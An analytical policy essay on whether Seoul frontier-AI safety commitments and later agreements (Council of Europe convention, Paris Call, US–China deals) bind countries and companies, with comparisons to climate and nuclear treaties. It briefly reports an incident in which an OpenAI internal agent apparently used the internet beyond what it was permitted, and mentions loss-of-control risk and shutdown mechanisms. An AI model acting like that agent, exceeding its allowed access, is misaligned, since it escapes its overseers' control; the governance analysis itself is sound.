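It is also unclear how far Australia's measures will reach. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), a parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to require companies that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them. A company can avoid that requirement by training its models elsewhere. The rapid review advises the government to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research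 and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" over them. Australia would thus have to attract the companies before it could supervise them properly, even though the United States, which already had authority over OpenAI, had signed the same Declaration.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October and said the company would support a mandatory reporting framework in Australia for incidents like this one. He added that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

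## Did AI companies keep the promises they made at Seoul in 2024?

Most of the companies kept the part of their promise that was easiest for outsiders to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they would handle severe risks from their models. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed have done so. But few of these frameworks define precisely when a model would be too dangerous, and several leading developers have weakened their promises to stop at that point.

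### What governments and companies promised

The governments at Seoul promised less than the companies did. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU, without China, aimed to develop shared definitions of when a model's risks become severe, known as risk thresholds, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at Paris, including some from the nuclear and aviation industries, to discuss thresholds. Six months later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still considered it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

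Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explaining what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

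This promise was voluntary, but a breach of it would be far easier to identify than a breach of the Bletchley Declaration. It has a deadline, requires a public document, and states that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The Commitments do leave companies some discretion, however. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, including in the sentence on who helps to set the thresholds. Companies should take input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so a company could presumably decide that its government need not be involved. The companies also promised to share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments, again "as appropriate". OpenAI's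 home government is that of the United States, so Australia had no such role before the Medicare breach.

More importantly, each company is also free to choose its own thresholds, and it can change its approach later as long as it publishes its reasons.

### Who published a framework?

About a month after the deadline, METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the first 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI, and two came from later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count IBM's document, which only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

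The deadline probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so they didn't have to do anything new to keep that promise. But METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three, and its list had grown to 12 by March 2025. Some of the other companies might have published anyway, but the deadline fell between those dates and is the most likely reason so many published at once.

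Progress stopped after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still covered the same 12 companies when it was updated that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, found in July that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country, and the Commitments gave nobody the authority to act when a company did so.

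None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed. However, seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments within China in 2024, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

AI companies had a mixed record on earlier promises too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute this access. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The companies that signed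 first generally scored higher, and the researchers suspected that the commitments were a better fit with those companies' business practices. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied, a good record may show only that the signatories promised what suited them.

### How much do the frameworks commit a company to?

A company could meet the deadline by publishing a document with very little in it. The table shows how many of the 20 signatories had included the main elements in a published framework, according to METR's counts from December 2025.

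| Element of the framework | Signatories with it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any published framework | 12 |
| Thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Conditions for halting both | 6 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company whose framework has no capability thresholds has not necessarily broken the promise, because the Commitments allow other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk. But a company that has not said when it would halt development or deployment has left out the most important part.

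*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

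These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding, and the researchers thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. Still, an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot fully explain the low scores, since other companies had already written better commitments. However, all the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, the company that came third, to write its framework.

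The thresholds were among the weakest parts. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for defining them in numbers, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker that meant. OpenAI showed that more precise wording is possible. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company stated what probability of a given harm it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds are strict enough.

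Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development. The companies thus kept the same discretion that governments had kept at Bletchley, on the decision where a firm promise would matter most.

### How the promises weakened

xAI's framework shows how much a few words can change. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft of February 2025 said that xAI "would" take various steps, while the final version of August 2025 mostly said "may". A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may notify it, and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards disappeared. So did some specific capability thresholds, after xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although its framework promised to share them.

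Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold was a substantial acceleration in AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compared the pace of research only with "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk its model would add to that already posed by competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes at either company. If neither published one, both seem to have broken the Commitments' rule that companies publish their reasons for changes, which is almost the only limit on how they can revise their frameworks. Anthropic's February 2026 policy removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but the company explained why at length. It therefore appears to have followed the rule while giving up one of the strongest promises in its framework.

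By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. These are four of the six companies that had set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. An expert reviewer for the institute's index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

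A serious argument for such conditions is that, if any one reckless developer could cause a disaster, a company that stops alone falls behind without preventing it. The same is true of a country. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards. But if every company may lower its standards when another does, one company's decision can weaken standards at all of them. A conditional promise works better when it has a clear trigger and each company can check what the others are doing, and the companies' frameworks provide little of either.

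All these studies mainly assess documents. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear which is true. It noted that Anthropic and G42 had committed to outside reviews, but Anthropic's would check only whether it follows its procedures, not whether the results are safe.

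The Medicare breach shows that the documents can have gaps. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, collected before the breach, OpenAI said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Commitments required OpenAI to assess a model before deploying it, but an internal agent may never reach that stage. They call for earlier assessments, before and during training, "as appropriate".

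### From company policy to law

Lawmakers have since made parts of these frameworks compulsory. Developers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that follow the code must have a "safety and security framework", which a speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* described as the companies' existing policies under another name. Companies now have to give this document to the EU's AI Office.

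The code is also stricter than the Seoul text. Companies must cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) still uses the word "appropriate", but explains that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art". This sets a standard for the word, and the AI Office can question how a company interprets it. It also changes the effect of competition, because when one company improves its safeguards, the others may have to do more.

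Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. This makes a previously unenforceable promise legally binding, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies also still choose their own thresholds. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the law could encourage companies to write vague ones.

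The laws have already affected what companies write. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. It covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures as in California's law. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its April 2026 version added loss of control. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so Californian law or its own judgement may explain the addition.

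### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

On the more hopeful reading, Seoul was a step towards binding rules. The EU and California both adopted the idea of a safety framework within about 16 months of the summit. Seoul helped to make this specialist practice normal, although the idea predated the summit and both legislatures were already working on rules for frontier AI. By the time lawmakers required frameworks, a dozen companies had written one. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical.

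Britain fits the less hopeful reading, that voluntary promises take the place of law. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A year later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI. Ministers could point to the Commitments, but these probably did not cause the lack of a law, because the government had preferred voluntary measures before Seoul. In a 2022 policy paper described by Ritchie and colleagues, it told regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on AI developers.

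Companies have sometimes opposed laws that would make their promises binding. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI opposed California's law, although it had already agreed at Seoul to the law's central requirement, which is to publish a framework. A company may have good reasons to keep a promise voluntary, such as avoiding conflicting state rules, but a voluntary promise is easier to withdraw.

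Each reading is therefore right about some places. The voluntary frameworks gave tested material to lawmakers who were already working on rules, while governments that did not want to legislate had only the companies' promises. The promises did not lead governments to bind themselves to each other in either case, and the EU and California have not adopted a common threshold.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. California cannot impose a pause on a company in China, and companies cannot easily verify each other's compliance without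 help from governments.

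## Do the agreements made since 2023 leave less to each country's choice?

Some of the later agreements leave countries less choice on particular points, but none commits both the United States and China to a common standard for how their companies build and test frontier AI. China has not joined the texts with the firmest wording, and the United States has at most signed them. The texts that both countries accepted either require nothing definite or cover a narrow subject.

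The table compares seven agreements. "Strongest wording" means the strongest language about what the signatories themselves will do.

| Agreement | Signatories | US and China | Strongest wording | What it leaves open | Deadline | Checking | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US only | "strive" to promote cooperation | What kind of safety body to have, if any | None | None | None |
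| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 9 countries and the EU on the first day, others later | US signed, China did not | "shall" | How to cover companies; national security is exempt | First report within two years of joining | Reports to the other parties; national oversight bodies | Talks between the parties, no court |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | China only | "will keep addressing" some risks | Almost everything | None | None | None |
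| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Both | Support for voluntary initiatives | Whether to take part | None | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries at first, and the European Commission | Neither | "call for" | Whether to do what it calls for | None | Only a proposal for a body to "enable verification" | None |
| US–China deals, September and November 2026 | 2 countries | Both | Humans "should always be involved" | What counts as an incident, or as involvement | A dialogue by November 2026 | None announced | None announced |
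| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries, and nine or ten companies | Neither | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Which standards to comply with; when outsiders test | None | National authorities and some outside testing | None |

### From Seoul to New Delhi

The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. In it, they supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, but a country could choose a research programme or another kind of institution instead.

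The next day a larger group of ministers, again without China, set the Paris summit as the target date for their proposals on risk thresholds. This was the first date the summit process had set for work on a shared safety standard. CFG urged the governments to take the first steps towards common thresholds at Paris, but they did not adopt any there, and nobody was held accountable.

The Paris summit instead produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered access, jobs and energy much more than catastrophic risk. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, found no substantial safety commitments in it, although the first full International AI Safety Report had come out only weeks before. The signatories "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made at Seoul. A commentary on the trade portal eTrade for all judged this barely stronger than ignoring the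 commitments and far weaker than endorsing them.

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused to sign even this text, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance had warned against heavy regulation in his summit speech, while a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

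The United States returned a year later, in February 2026, when it joined China and more than 80 others in endorsing the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI, affirmed national sovereignty and promoted voluntary initiatives. By the breach test it is even weaker than Bletchley, whose signatories had at least resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks.

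### A treaty that lets countries choose how to cover companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced a binding treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped negotiate it, but China did not. It mainly addresses harms such as discrimination and threats to elections, although its rules on managing risk are broad enough to cover some frontier models.

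The convention uses "shall" throughout, a verb missing from the Bletchley Declaration. Under article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI systems used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them. The rules for all other private activity are looser. A party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

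This choice was a compromise. The United States and several other countries wanted a treaty limited to the public sector, while the European Commission wanted one that covered companies too. The EU plans to carry out the convention through its AI Act, which binds companies directly. Another party could decide that voluntary guidance is appropriate and rely on that instead.

The clause is still an improvement on "as appropriate" at Bletchley. Each party must deal with private companies in some way, and it declares to the others how it has chosen to do so. However, the convention sets no minimum for "other appropriate measures". If one party licensed its AI developers and another only published a leaflet for them, the second would have a weak argument under the convention's "object and purpose", but no court would hear the case.

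Other provisions leave more room:

- **National security.** Article 3 does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Research.** The convention generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
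- **Testing before release.** Article 16 requires parties to adopt measures for managing risk, but these need to include testing before first use only "where appropriate".
- **Bans.** Each party shall assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses of AI "where it considers" them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is self-judging wording of the kind found in many arms control treaties.

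The Medicare breach shows how much these provisions leave out. OpenAI was a private company using an agent internally, so if the United States had been a party to the convention, it could have chosen its own "appropriate measures" for such companies. It might also have argued that the research exemption applied. The convention would not have required OpenAI to warn the Australian government.

The convention holds countries to their commitments more firmly than the summit declarations do, though it does not penalize those that fall short. Article 24 requires each party to report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the parties discuss the treaty's operation at a regular conference. Article 26 requires national oversight bodies with the independence and powers to do their job. Under article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means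 must negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

The convention binds nobody until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Nine countries and the EU signed on the first day, including the United States and Britain, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. A year after it opened for signature, nobody had ratified it. The choice over companies may have helped persuade the United States to sign, but it did so under President Biden, and President Trump's government has rejected global governance of AI. The negotiators weakened the treaty for every party partly to suit the United States, which may never join.

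### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders published on 21 September, does not contain the familiar hedges "as appropriate" and "national circumstances". It calls on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

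That list contains most of what critics had found lacking at Bletchley. But its items are requests, mostly to others, so a signatory that never makes testing mandatory in its own country breaks no promise. The word "mandatory" oddly appears in the demand on companies, although only governments can require an unwilling company to test. The boldest proposal, the new institution, is worded with the most cautious verb, "explore".

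The Call has no clause such as "as appropriate", but it still leaves everything to each country's discretion because it imposes no duty that such a clause could qualify.

The Call may still be useful as a public statement of position. Anthony Albanese signed it for Australia. It probably had little to do with his government's later plan for an AI safety regulator, which ministers linked to the Medicare breach. But domestic critics can cite it if the Australian law turns out to be weaker than what Albanese asked of others.

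The first version had signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. Another government may have joined, because the text was open to endorsement, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, which matters more than the exact count. Britain's absence was the most surprising, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency.

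### What the United States and China agreed

The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, made their own, much narrower arrangements. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House therefore named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

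Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these contacts with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails. Roytburg described a September meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That dialogue did not become a regular one, so this one may not either.

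An incident channel suits rivals because neither side has to trust the other's motives or change its own AI policy to benefit. If an American AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese system, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it was not an attack. But the announcements did not define an incident, require either side to report one or set a time limit. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not add a duty to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents until 1971. So far, the United States and China have announced only the equivalent of the hotline.

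Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This would be an important step if it meant common limits on frontier models, but the stronger Reuters account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not confirm it. That account covers a pledge on military AI, mentions other safeguards only in passing, and does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails", which is best treated as an unconfirmed description of the talks.

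The military pledge is better supported, though the account comes only from the US side. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first statement covers every military decision, but the second would let AI act alone in minor operations. Bessent then restated the agreement in its narrower form, saying that no major operation should start without human involvement.

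Neither version leaves the matter to national circumstances, so on this one subject the two powers appear to have accepted a minimum duty. That duty also goes beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which was that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the words "major" and "involved" are vague. An officer could be called "involved" whether they approve a hundred targets in a minute or spend an hour on each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

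The pledge also does not involve the companies that develop frontier models, and Bessent was careful to separate it from the competition between them. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

### The Paris Call

The most detailed promises are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026 at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. Unusually, both governments and companies signed it. Companies cannot normally be parties to a treaty, so their signatures are one sign that the Call is a political rather than a legal commitment.

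The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, but notes that the list was still being updated. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The simplest explanation is that these three confirmed their signatures after the first list went out, although the Dutch text dates all nine signatures to 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still listed six countries that evening, apparently from the earlier list.

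Nine is therefore the better figure, though Britain's signature is slightly less certain than the others. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the discussion but does not mention a signature. The Dutch list also has only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

The wording also differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one, so the word may have been a late addition. It appears only in the introduction, not in any of the specific commitments.

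The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life. No other text in the table has such strong language about company conduct. However, "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards, so developers in two countries can comply strictly while doing very different things, and developers in a country without such standards have nothing to comply with.

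It is also unclear which country's authority counts. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but the US government did not, and a French or Canadian authority would have little power over what the companies do in their American offices. The discretion clause now applies to the standard for meeting the duty instead of the duty itself, so each country still decides how much the duty requires.

The same paragraph contains an unqualified promise of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers make a weaker promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The final phrase may weaken the promise most, because a company that already lets outsiders test its models can continue as before, and one that does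 not can say that testing would be inconsistent with its existing practice. A company unsure which promise applies would presumably rely on the weaker one, since it deals specifically with developers.

Other promises are firmer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration:

- Developers commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use".
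- They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable concerns about systemic risks.
- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

An outsider could check most of these, such as whether a whistleblower channel or a repository exists. The reference to internal use also closes a gap that the Medicare breach had exposed. But there are no dates, so a government without a whistleblower channel in 2028 could reply that it was still working on one.

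The wording is loosest on incident reporting, the subject on which Australia most needed help. The signatories are "committed" to information sharing and early warning in general, but on the details they only recognise "the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI could have signed the Call in May and warned Australia just as late without breaking this commitment.

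CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argued that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no common limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty, and gives nobody the job of deciding whether a signatory has complied. A developer that found its model to be extremely dangerous would have to disclose the known risks, but the Call does not state a level of risk at which the developer would have to stop.

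Macron defended the text by saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. There is a better case for it. The companies that signed have publicly accepted that safeguards must cover models they use internally, which makes it harder for them to call such a rule impractical if a parliament proposes it. A common format for test results would also help governments that cannot test models themselves. And the Call gives a role to the existing network of safety institutes. The United States did not sign but belongs to that network, so some of the technical work could still reach it.

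Both views are reasonable because they concern different parts of the document. The Call is a fair basis for common methods and shutdown rules, but it barely begins to limit dangerous models, and CeSIA's complaint applies fully to that part.

### Does firmer wording cost signatures?

Agreements that leave less to each country's choice seem to lose the most important countries. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments, 11 have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. These counts show roughly how much of the industry the governments in each agreement could regulate at home.

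The countries behind the Bletchley Declaration are home to all 20, and those behind the Seoul Declaration are home to 15. The countries behind the Call for Control are home to three (Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates), and those behind the Paris Call are home to two (Cohere and Mistral). This measure is crude because it counts Cohere and OpenAI equally, ignores Google DeepMind's base in London, and leaves out the EU's power to regulate foreign companies that sell there. But no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between 20 and two.

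The pattern has exceptions. The United States signed a treaty that repeatedly uses "shall", then five months later, under a new government, refused to sign the softly worded Paris statement of 2025. Britain also refused the 2025 statement, partly because it was vague, and then signed the firmer Paris Call. With only seven texts, and elections held between them, it is impossible to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who was in power.

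An agreement's wording may also matter less than who would hold authority under it. Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the Call for Control, which committed its signatories to nothing but proposed an international institution. Seven weeks later all three signed the Paris Call, which uses stronger verbs but leaves standards to national authorities. This is only suggestive, because France was the host and the other two may have had diplomatic reasons. But it fits what governments have said about sovereignty. Several seem more willing to promise strict standards than to let anyone else decide what counts as strict.

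Countries did not reliably support strict terms either. Only five of the 20 countries in the Call for Control were on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories in November. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain were among those missing, although they could still sign.

The Paris Call lets companies sign directly, even if their government has not. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, five of the 20 Seoul signatories, have done so. Their participation covers much more of frontier development than the governments could have covered alone, but Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer did not sign. The companies that signed can also change their minds, as several did with their Seoul promises, and their own government would have no duty to stop them.

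## How have agreements that allow for national circumstances worked in other fields?

Agreements that allow for national circumstances have worked best where governments also accepted a common standard and faced real consequences for ignoring it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer countries extra time and money, and its members have since stopped making nearly all of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally covered. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty, yet governments rewrite their laws to stay off its lists of countries with weak controls. The Paris climate agreement and the Convention on Nuclear Safety are binding treaties, but a government that does little under either mostly faces criticism. Their effects have been smaller or harder to trace.

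### Paris: a duty to file a plan

The UNFCCC's 2015 *Paris Agreement* uses the same hedges as the Bletchley Declaration but puts them in different places. Under article 4, each country "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a climate plan and file a new one every five years. National circumstances affect the content of the plan, which each government chooses for itself, but they do not excuse a country from filing one.

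The treaty limits that choice with a ratchet, a rule under which commitments can rise but not fall. Each plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A government must also take measures "with the aim of achieving" its targets, but missing them does not in itself break the treaty. Countries report their emissions, experts review the reports, and every five years the parties assess their collective progress. A committee promotes compliance, but the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

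In July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded in an advisory opinion that governments have only limited discretion over their plans under the Paris Agreement, and that these plans must be capable of contributing adequately to the treaty's temperature goal. That goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The opinion is not binding, but it shows that a court can limit the discretion a flexible clause gives governments when the treaty also contains a measurable goal, which the Bletchley Declaration does not.

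Governments have been slow even to file their plans, the part that is a firm duty. Plans for 2035 were due in February 2025, and 95 percent of countries missed the deadline, according to *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), an account of that year's "emissions gap" report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By the next report, in October 2026, about two thirds had filed.

The plans also fall far short of the goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even if countries carried them out in full, global emissions would fall by only 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. The world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, and keeping the overshoot as small as possible would require a cut of 45 percent. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the difference in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of global emissions in 2025. The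 plans would not even achieve the 24 percent cut needed to stay below 2°C.

The trend since 2015 is more encouraging. The policies in force when governments adopted the treaty were projected to cause just under 4°C of warming this century, according to Tandon and Keating. Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* reports a projection of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under the latest pledges, if kept. Most of this improvement seems to have come early. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, projects 2.7°C under current policies and finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years.

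It is unclear how much of the drop of more than one degree is due to the treaty. UNEP called Paris "pivotal" in 2025, but also noted that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Cheap solar panels would have replaced some coal without any treaty, but government support helped make them cheap, and some of that support came from climate policies that Paris encouraged. The treaty therefore probably passes the change test.

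Compliance is a poor guide here too. Tandon and Keating report that Turkey and Russia are on course to cut emissions faster than they pledged, while Britain and Canada will probably miss their targets. Turkey and Russia will have the better compliance record because they promised less than they were going to do anyway. Letting each country set its own target rewards this kind of caution.

Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement easily. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left for the second time a year later. UNEP estimated that its exit would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, but the treaty gave the other members no way to respond beyond objecting.

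### Nuclear safety: "appropriate steps" and questions from other countries

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, comes closest to turning "as appropriate" into law. Many of its articles require each party to take "appropriate steps" towards a result, such as enough trained staff at a nuclear plant or a working emergency plan. The duty is binding, but the Convention does not list the steps. Instead, governments have to explain theirs to each other every three years.

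For the latest review, governments had to submit national reports by September 2025. They then sent each other written questions and had until March 2026 to answer. In April, delegations met in Vienna for two weeks to discuss the reports in seven groups that mixed countries with large nuclear industries and countries with none. Each group agreed on a list of problems for each country to address in its next report.

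The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows that most governments took the review seriously. They asked 5,481 written questions, about 56 per party, and received answers to 96 percent of them on time. The review groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. But 11 of the 98 parties did not attend, and 13 filed no report. The parties concluded that such gaps limit the review's effectiveness.

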